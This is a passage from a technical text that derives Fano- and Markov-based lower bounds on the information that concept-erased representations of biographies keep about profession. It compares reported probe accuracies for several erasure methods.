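3. Assume that U has finitely many possible values, at least Δ apart, and round the estimate to the nearest one. This gives the wrong value only if the estimate is off by at least Δ/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 4L²ε/Δ².
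4. Let δ be this probability limit, or the error of blind guessing if that is smaller. Fano's inequality then gives I(U;Z|C) ≥ H(U) − h(δ) − δ·log2(N−1), where N is the number of possible values of U.

The decoder acts as the probe and U as the label. A high lower bound is the goal here, whereas in an erasure audit it would mean that the representation still holds substantial information about the concept.

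For example, suppose U has 1,024 equally likely values (10 bits) and L and Δ are both 1. A reconstruction error of 0.0025 limits δ to 1%, so at least 9.82 bits remain. The guaranteed minimum falls to 8.53 bits at an error of 0.025 and to zero at 0.25.

The guarantee can hold even if the erasure fails, since a code that kept all of X, including gender, would satisfy it. It also can't give a number of bits for the biographies, because nobody observes U or knows L and Δ. The assumption that U and C are independent doesn't hold for the biographies, since some professions have many more women than others. When Simai and colleagues gradually increased this kind of dependence in a simulation, the concept stayed hidden, but the codes lost more and more of the part of U related to the concept.

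The profession probe measures what survives more directly. At about 56% gender accuracy, Simai and colleagues' codes allow about 74% profession accuracy. The most common profession covers about 30% of the biographies, so the earlier relative-entropy bound guarantees D(0.26‖0.70) = 0.59 bits of profession information. For Obliviator at a similar gender accuracy, profession accuracy is about 56%, which guarantees 0.21 bits. If the eraser also uses the profession labels, accuracy is about 61%, which guarantees 0.30 bits. The autoencoder's codes allow better predictions, but comparing lower bounds doesn't prove that they hold more information.

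The most useful missing figures here are the frequencies of all 28 professions, because the ordinary and fixed-prior Fano bounds both depend on them. If the other 27 professions were equally common, the label would have 4.21 bits of entropy, and the same 74% accuracy would guarantee at least 2.15 bits of information instead of 0.59. The real frequencies are probably less even, which would lower the 2.15-bit figure, but knowing them would allow us to replace a very weak bound without training another probe.
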